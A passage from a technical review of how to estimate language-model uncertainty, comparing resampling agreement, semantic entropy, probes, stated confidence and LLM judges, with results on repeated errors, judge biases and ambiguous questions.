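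*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar pattern on the admission test for American law schools. On one 77-question test, leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92 to 97% of questions and repeated their few errors in every sample. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models each gave the same answer in every sample on just 35 to 45% of the questions, and they gained about four to five percentage points from voting.

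*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) suggests that consistency can be a warning sign when choosing between medical models. It measured how steadily each model applied a medical concept across related prompts, which is broader than whether a model repeats an answer. Among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it, so the result does not help decide which answers to withhold.

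Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but post-training may be one cause. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 figure can't be typical of chat models in general, because those in the *Nature* paper scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Huang and colleagues report it alongside an experiment that resampled only near-certain errors, which are the hardest case for any consistency method.

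### Adding a probe on a second model

The last row of the table is the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. A second model processes the question together with the first model's answer, and a second probe reads its internal states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ on held-out questions. Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 of their tests, by 0.015 to 0.10. A large second model from a different family worked best. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding Llama 3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Almost all of that gain came from the larger model, whose probe scored 0.874 by itself.

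The method relies on different models making different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model has to process the answer only once, which takes much less computation than drawing ten more samples. But the operator needs labelled training examples and access to both models' internal states, so the method loses the two main practical advantages of resampling.

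### High agreement on hard questions

Tan and colleagues sorted errors by whether they varied. An operator can't do that in advance and needs to know how often an answer with high agreement is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied this using 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each run drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

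Ding compared the agreement rate with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome look smaller than they are. If $q$ is the share of right answers and there are no ties in the agreement rate,

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,q(1-q)}\;(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

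so even a perfect ranking has a correlation of at most 0.87. By this formula, Ding's results correspond to AUROCs of very roughly 0.6 to 0.85. The higher values come from AIME, where two samples are unlikely to coincide by accident.

The results on GPQA Diamond were considerably worse:

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Share of those that were wrong |
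|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but it was still wrong on 48% of the questions where agreement among its answers was at least 0.8, compared with 52% of all questions. An operator who accepted only high-agreement answers would therefore have rejected the answers to almost a quarter of the questions and reduced the error rate by four percentage points.

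Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. For 48 questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Operators who use multiple-choice questions should probably shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

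The 48% figure is approximate because of how the data were collected. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or the times of the runs, and a few benchmark questions appear to have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement, 0.89 compared with 0.82, at the same accuracy of 48%. This supports the finding that GPT-4.1 is overconfident, but the rerun was too small to confirm that agreement ranks its answers less well.

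An exploratory test on three Claude models, with ten samples per question, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For the smaller Sonnet 4.6, the error rate among high-agreement answers was 20%. The results also suggest that a second model may repeat the first one's errors. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice the rate that Ding expected from chance.

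### What reasoning changes

Most current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the GPT-4.1 runs largely did not test this. Reasoning models are difficult to compare with ordinary ones because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Two sizes of Qwen3 provided this comparison. The full study drew 74,944 samples from eight models on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6.

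Voting fails when wrong answers coincide, so Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. If a question has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six wrong samples split into groups of three, two and one, $C$ is 8/30, or about 0.27. If all six are identical, it is 1. The averages for the two Qwen3 models were:

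| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. Selection could explain this, because a model that reasons gets the easier questions right, and its remaining errors come from harder ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Reasoning still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left. The direction of the effect looks solid for Qwen3, but its size is uncertain. The comparison covered only two models, and four of the ten original differences have confidence intervals that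 include zero.

Reasoning also makes errors less frequent. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. Voting then has fewer errors to correct, but the remaining errors tend to be more alike. These two effects roughly cancel in the accuracy gain from voting. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

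Agreement remained a useful uncertainty score for Qwen3 with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four benchmarks combined. With reasoning off, it was slightly higher in every case. These results are much better than those for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, partly because that benchmark is unusually hard for any uncertainty score.

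Lucky guesses explain some of the difficulty. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses among the options on the rest. If $a$ is its accuracy and $c$ the chance of a lucky guess, then $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so under these assumptions the best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions for which it gave a valid option. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random among the four options, more than half of those right answers would be lucky guesses, and the highest AUROC it could reach would be 0.735. Its actual AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but less so than a comparison with 1 would suggest. For GPT-4.1, at 48% accuracy, the same assumption gives a ceiling of about 0.82, so guessing cannot account for most of its poor ranking.

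### Weighting the votes by confidence

If repeated errors came with low confidence, a weighted vote could correct some of them. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting each sample by a confidence signal, such as its token probabilities or its length, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five reached the usual 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain one in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

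One reason may be that a confidence signal can change its meaning when reasoning is on. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the final answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so higher confidence raised the predicted chance of a correct answer in the first mode and lowered it in the second. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer, and the final probability mostly reflects how firmly it did so. But the weight was negative in both modes for Qwen3-32B, and Althoubi gives no confidence intervals. Each weight also describes only what a signal adds to agreement and the other signals, so a negative weight does not show that the probability is misleading by itself. Anyone who combines token probabilities with agreement should refit the combination after changing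 the reasoning mode.

### When agreement is useful

The practical case for consistency methods is strong. An operator can apply them to a new subject without labelled examples, using any model that returns text. The trained classifier in the *Nature* paper did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it uses no training questions. Althoubi's fitted formula combined agreement with five other signals, but on new benchmarks it did no better than agreement alone.

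Agreement can also save money even when it is too weak to certify an answer. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus, which cut the samples needed per question from 50 to about 20 with the same error rate. The savings matter most with reasoning models. In Althoubi's tests, a Qwen3 answer with reasoning took about 6,300 tokens on average, so eight samples took about 50,000.

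For short, structured outputs, the method can be simple. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extract the final number or option letter from each of five samples and compute the entropy of the results, without using a model to group the answers. They tested two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models on 130 prompts, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. They report that this method matches semantic entropy, but their version of semantic entropy also groups answers by exact match, so the two scores could hardly differ.

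When all five samples agreed, the answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases, or 9.5%. When at least one differed, it was wrong in 61 of 99 cases, or 62%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. For 30 of the prompts, which set rules such as "use no digits", the extracted "answer" was the output of a program that checked whether the response obeyed the rule. An operator with such a program could run it instead of measuring agreement. On those prompts the AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.68 for mathematics problems and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions.

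With five samples, the smallest entropy above zero is 0.50 nats, from a split of four to one. Any threshold below that therefore has the same effect: the model answers only when all five samples agree. In this study, this rule kept 81% of the answers and raised accuracy from 81% to 90.5%. However, 40 of the 101 errors remained because the models had given the same wrong answer five times.

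## Asking a model to judge an answer or state its confidence

Resampling can't flag a wrong dose that the model gives every time, but a pharmacist who read the answer would probably notice it. Judge methods put a language model in the pharmacist's place. Papers often group four procedures under names like "self-evaluation", although the four need different access and can give different results. Suppose the question is again the dose for a 15-kilogram child, and the model answers 500 milligrams when the right range is 150 to 225:

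| Procedure | Example prompt | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "Give the dose, then the probability (0–100%) that it is correct." | Text output | A few tokens, or a second call if the operator asks afterwards |
| Probability of "true" | "Proposed dose: 500 mg. Is this correct? Reply True or False." | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Self-grading | "You answered 500 mg. Check this and reply Correct or Incorrect." | Text output | One call, longer if the model reasons first |
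| Independent judge | "Another system answered 500 mg. Check this and reply Correct or Incorrect." | Text output from a second model | One call to the second model |

The probability-of-true method, often written P(True), comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The operator asks the model whether an answer is true or false and reads the probability it gave to "True", whichever word it writes. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. Anthropic's researchers found that the method worked better when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Without access to token probabilities, the operator can ask many times and count the replies, but this takes much more compute.

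Self-grading and independent judging use nearly the same prompt, but an independent judge may have information that the answering model lacks. Both kinds of judge need to see the answer, whereas the judge in the study by Sychev and colleagues rated only the difficulty of the question.

Judging an answer is much easier when the judge also has the correct answer. Goloburda and colleagues gave their judge the reference answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 98 to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. Nobody has reference answers in live use, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge can find errors without them.

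### Stated confidence since 2023

Interest in stated confidence grew after Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.140 for the model's own answer probabilities and 0.068 for stated confidence. On science questions, stated confidence reduced the ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

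Most of these models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples, which made the baseline in effect an agreement rate. Stated confidence was better calibrated than this agreement rate, but on ChatGPT's science answers it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Current models seem to rank their answers better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. They also tested what they call P(True), but the model wrote that number in a second call, so it was another form of stated confidence. It did worse than the first stated confidence for DeepSeek and better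 for Sonnet.

The two models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are rough. They also depended on careful grading. The automatic grader had marked seven right answers wrong, and the researchers found them only by checking every apparent error by hand. A right answer given with 95% confidence but graded as wrong looks like overconfidence.

Asking for several guesses has held up better than most other prompting advice from 2023. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case, but those that made the model compare candidate answers generally did well. One newer version of this approach adds "none of the above" to the list of candidates and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and Zhang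 also warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

### Rejecting an answer that never changes

Token probabilities and resampling both depend on how likely the model is to produce an answer. A model asked to judge an answer instead estimates how likely that answer is to be right. A model can write a dose of 500 milligrams with a probability of 0.97 and still reject it on review, if it has learned the dosing rule of 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram and calculates that 500 milligrams is 33 milligrams per kilogram. If it has learned the wrong rule, it will probably approve the wrong dose.

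This may explain why the probability-of-true method performed unevenly on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected. Each of their four models judged its own answers. The average AUROC was 0.72 on trivia but 0.61 on science. Qwen2.5-14B scored only 0.53 on science, which is close to guessing.

The trivia results from Meyer and colleagues also suggest that a model can state lower confidence in a wrong answer even when it keeps giving that answer. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. A score that doesn't separate those four errors from right answers can have an AUROC of at most 5/9 + ½ × 4/9, or 0.78. The AUROC of DeepSeek's stated confidence was well above that, so its confidence must have been lower for at least some of those four errors.

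An independent judge should in principle be better at catching a model's self-consistent errors, since Tan and colleagues found that a second model seldom repeats them. But a model that would answer a question differently on its own may still accept a wrong answer when asked to judge it.

### Errors that judges share

Models learn from overlapping text and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models even when they came from different developers.

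They then simulated a judge by marking all the other models' answers against one model's answers. This judge accepts any wrong answer that it would have given itself. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger ones. A real judge may do better because it sees the proposed answer and can think about it, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

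Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses on 400 pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence is

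$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, the three leading judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, with a correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs, were equivalent to about 3.5. But the small models were much less accurate, and the majority vote of the three leading judges was still the most accurate on the 400 pairs.

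Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because a wrong label counts as an error for every judge that gets the pair right. Wrong labels matter most when the judges rarely err. Comparing two answers is also a different task from deciding whether one answer is true.

Using a different type of judge may not avoid the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised decision model that scores text against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could overly literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

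### Preference for familiar text

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers shuffled and the models' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

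All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference, and showing the names reduced the bias slightly, so the models were probably responding to style or to their own standard for a good answer. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so a judge may sometimes have been right to prefer its own, but this is unlikely to explain why all eight did so.

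An operator who wants an uncertainty score needs a grade for a single answer, and the bias in these grades was less uniform. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but graded them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5, probably because it grades everything harshly. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. A threshold such as "at least 4 out of 5" is therefore stricter with some judges than with others.

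Longer answers also ranked higher, and doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Some of that gain may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists other documented biases, including biases for neat formatting and against expressions of doubt. A judge biased against doubt will mark down a model for honestly saying that it is unsure.

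A more basic problem is that model judges can favor fluent text. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than humans did. A judge with this bias partly duplicates the token-probability score, so it will tend to accept the same fluent, confident errors.

### How wording and scale change the verdict

A judge's verdict can depend on how the operator phrases the request. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges about 250 statements, using pairs of wordings such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure how often a judge disagrees with itself. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. The loss ranged from about 1 point for the steadiest judges to 14 for Magistral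 Small, and within one family of models the larger ones were not reliably steadier.

Grades on a scale were much less stable. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points. Merging the five grades into two removed 59% of that drop, so most of it came from small shifts between neighbouring grades.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when they tested five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when all verdicts match. Kappa was 0.89 when five judge models saw the same prompt repeatedly, but averaged 0.40 across wordings. For judgments of whether answers were correct, kappa across wordings was 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the judge. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached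 0.80.

Their wordings differed more than those in *JudgeSense*. People who compared the prompts rated how similar their tasks were at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what the prompts asked for. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the judges more consistent. A selective version achieved 86% of the improvement with about twice the compute of one prompt, instead of five times.

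A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded only the confidence question, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9% of answers. The wording may therefore determine whether an answer close to the threshold goes to the parent or the pharmacist.

The scores are also coarse. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1-70B mostly stated confidences of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. If 60% of answers have a confidence of 0.95, the operator has to accept or withhold all of them together. A finer scale alone won't solve this, because it makes the grade more sensitive to the prompt's wording. The probability-of-true method produces a continuous score when token probabilities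 are available. Otherwise, the operator can ask for a verdict using several wordings and take the share of "Correct" verdicts as the score, which gives some intermediate values.

### Whether confidence adds anything to consistency

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less compute than drawing ten samples, but it's less clear that the stated confidence contains different information. The most direct evidence comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. On test questions from topics outside the training set, the correlation between the confidence the models stated in words and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

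Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. The researchers compared it with consistency, which ignores whether the favoured option is right. For $M$ options and entropy $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the three others, including the correct one. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score will expose this error if it tracks accuracy but hide it if it tracks consistency.

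Whether the models' confidence tracked accuracy or consistency depended on how closely the test questions resembled the training data. In arithmetic, where the resemblance was close, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. The model gave high confidence to many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. Models trained on arithmetic also went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

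If stated confidence works the same way, an operator who combines it with semantic entropy is largely counting the same evidence twice, and neither score will flag an error the model makes consistently. This is an inference, because after training the researchers used a probe to read confidence from the model's internal states, before it answered and without any reasoning. The DeepSeek result above is evidence against this inference. Trivia may be familiar enough for a model to have learned where it tends to be wrong, but eight or nine errors per model are too few to tell.

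Other work shows how much training can achieve. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo and colleagues had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence $p$. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60%, and 0.24 by stating 95%.

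Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. Strongly overconfident errors (wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7) fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. A model could match both results by stating 36% every time, without learning anything about individual questions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), rules this out. Stating 36% every time would give about 0.230, and the trained model scored 0.166.

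Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when a step seemed doubtful. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without and 0 with. Under these rewards, using the marker scores higher on average when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions, which left 41% without a warning. Unlike a confidence number given at the end, the marker lets the system look up the doubtful fact before the model commits to an answer.

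Steyvers and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to new tasks. They trained models either to state their confidence in a single answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for stated confidence rose by 0.17 on average. The gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training had not covered. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, although training on both improved both. The training therefore doesn't seem to produce a general ability to judge whether an answer is likely to be correct.

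Their training targets also came from consistency. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured the agreement, and converted it to the accuracy typical of that level of agreement. If answers with full agreement are right 85% of the time, the model learns to state about 85% for all of them, including the 15% that are wrong. This is a good way to get the benefit of resampling from a single answer, but it gives the model no reason to doubt an error it makes consistently. Guo and colleagues' reward does give it a reason, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. However, Yax and colleagues also trained on true accuracy, and their models learned to predict it mainly for familiar questions.

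### Checking a judge before relying on it

To test a judge, the operator needs questions from the intended use with trusted answers, and wrong answers that the system actually gave, because invented errors are often too easy to spot. The most useful errors are those that the model repeats in every sample, since the judge is there to catch errors that comparing samples would miss. Suppose that 60 of 100 errors vary between samples and 40 do not, and that the judge rejects 80 of the 100. If it rejects all 60 that vary, it catches only half of the 40 repeated errors.

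A judge that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of wrong answers, so the test should also contain known right answers, including short, plainly formatted and hedged ones, which judges tend to mark down. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building a judge's error rates into the analysis instead of treating its verdicts as the truth, and allowing those rates to differ between parts of the data. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, it passes 875 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It also sends 45 right answers to the pharmacist.

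The judge should then assess the same answers again, with the prompt reworded in four or five ways. If the verdict on an answer changes with the wording, the system can treat that answer as uncertain. If many verdicts change, a yes-or-no question may give more consistent verdicts than a scale.

Finally, a judge from another developer should grade the same set. The most important result is the list of known errors that both judges accept, because the second judge doesn't help catch those. A judge may grade its own model's answers highly because they are good, so the operator can check for bias by comparing its grades with trusted ones, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of model and judge separately, so the operator has to repeat these checks whenever either one changes.

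## Separating unclear questions from missing knowledge

Even a carefully tested judge returns only one uncertainty score per answer, which is not enough to decide whether to look up a dose or ask for the child's weight. The score can also be wrong. Having several right answers to a question raises it even when the model knows them all, and it can stay low when a question is too unclear for anyone to answer safely.

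Uncertainty rises with the number of right answers. If a question has $N$ right answers and the model gives each a probability of $1/N$, the uncertainty of any one of them is $-\log(1/N) = \log N$. With four right answers, that is 1.39 nats. A model without the relevant knowledge that guesses uniformly among four options, only one of them right, has the same uncertainty. Resampling doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both models spread their answers over four groups.

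An unclear question has the reverse effect when the model silently picks one reading. Suppose a parent asks for a paracetamol dose without giving the child's weight, and the model assumes a typical toddler and answers 200 milligrams in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is zero, but for an 8-kilogram baby that dose is 25 milligrams per kilogram, above the upper limit of 15.

### The same facts asked in three ways

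To measure both effects, Goloburda and colleagues built sets of three questions about the same fact. The sources of uncertainty they compare also appear in an earlier classification by Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*. They started from 592 questions that each came with a list of right answers, and had GPT-5 write three versions:

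- For a question with one right answer, the researchers picked an answer from the list at random, and GPT-5 added details to the question that ruled out the others.
- For a question with several right answers, it asked for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- For an unclear question, it took the version with one right answer and removed a detail the reader needs, for example by changing "the Jammu region" to "that region".

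Graduate students then checked every version and searched the web to confirm the single answers. GPT-5 often cut the unclear questions down to "Who said that?", and the students had to edit 218 of them, compared with 67 and 48 of the other two kinds. They dropped a triplet if any of its questions failed, which left 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

The researchers ran 16 scoring methods on five models. GPT-5 graded the answers, and a reply to an unclear question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or refused. The table gives average prediction-rejection ratios (PRR, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one) for some of the methods that Goloburda and colleagues tested:

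| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Sequence entropy from samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Two-step stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

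The two best methods for questions with one right answer lost the most when all the questions were mixed. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the model's greedy answer. If that answer is metformin and the other samples name other suitable diabetes drugs, little probability lies close to it, so a good answer looks doubtful. In two-step stated confidence, the model answers, is shown its answer, and gives a probability that it is right. On the mixed questions, semantic density fell from first place to tenth of 16, and stated confidence fell from second to fifteenth. The best method on the mixed questions reached only 0.426.

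These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one right answer | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
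| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 account for almost nine-tenths of the average drop in semantic entropy's performance, which hardly changed for Qwen and improved slightly for the small Llama. A plausible reason is that stronger models know more of the right answers, so more of the variation in their samples is among correct answers. The GPT-4.1 figures are also noisy, since the model made only 28 errors on the questions with one right answer and 44 on those with several.

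Unclear questions lowered semantic entropy's PRR in all five models. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, and three never did. The prompt's instruction to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer" probably contributed. A chatbot without that instruction might ask more often. Stated confidence performed best here for Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, with PRRs of about 0.53, so some models can apparently detect an unclear question even while answering it.

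All the questions were short and factual, and none of the models reasoned before answering. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large either effect is for current reasoning models or for long clinical notes.

### Why spread stops indicating ignorance

The mathematics behind the first failure comes from Tomov and colleagues. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution. The cross-entropy between them splits into two parts:

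$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, $H(p^*)$, is the variability that comes from the question itself. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true distribution $p^*$, and is treated as the model's knowledge gap.

When only one answer $y^*$ is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the gap is $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees a gap. For example, if the entropy over four possible answers is at least 1 nat, no answer can have a probability above 0.67, so the gap is at least 0.40 nats whichever answer is right.

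Low entropy gives only a probabilistic guarantee that an answer is right. Suppose a model's average gap is 0.3 nats and its entropy is below 0.2 nats on 70% of questions. Entropy that low means one answer has a probability of about 0.95 or more. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most about 0.05, and the gap is about 3 nats or more. Gaps that large can occur on at most about 10% of all questions, or the average would exceed 0.3. The model can therefore be wrong on at most about 14% of the low-entropy questions. This bound helps explain why entropy works on trivia benchmarks.

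Both guarantees fail when $p^*$ is spread out. For any distribution the model produces, one possible $p^*$ gives a gap of zero and another gives a gap of at least $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. Comparing several models doesn't solve this by itself. Three models that each output a different correct drug disagree completely, but their average may match $p^*$ exactly.

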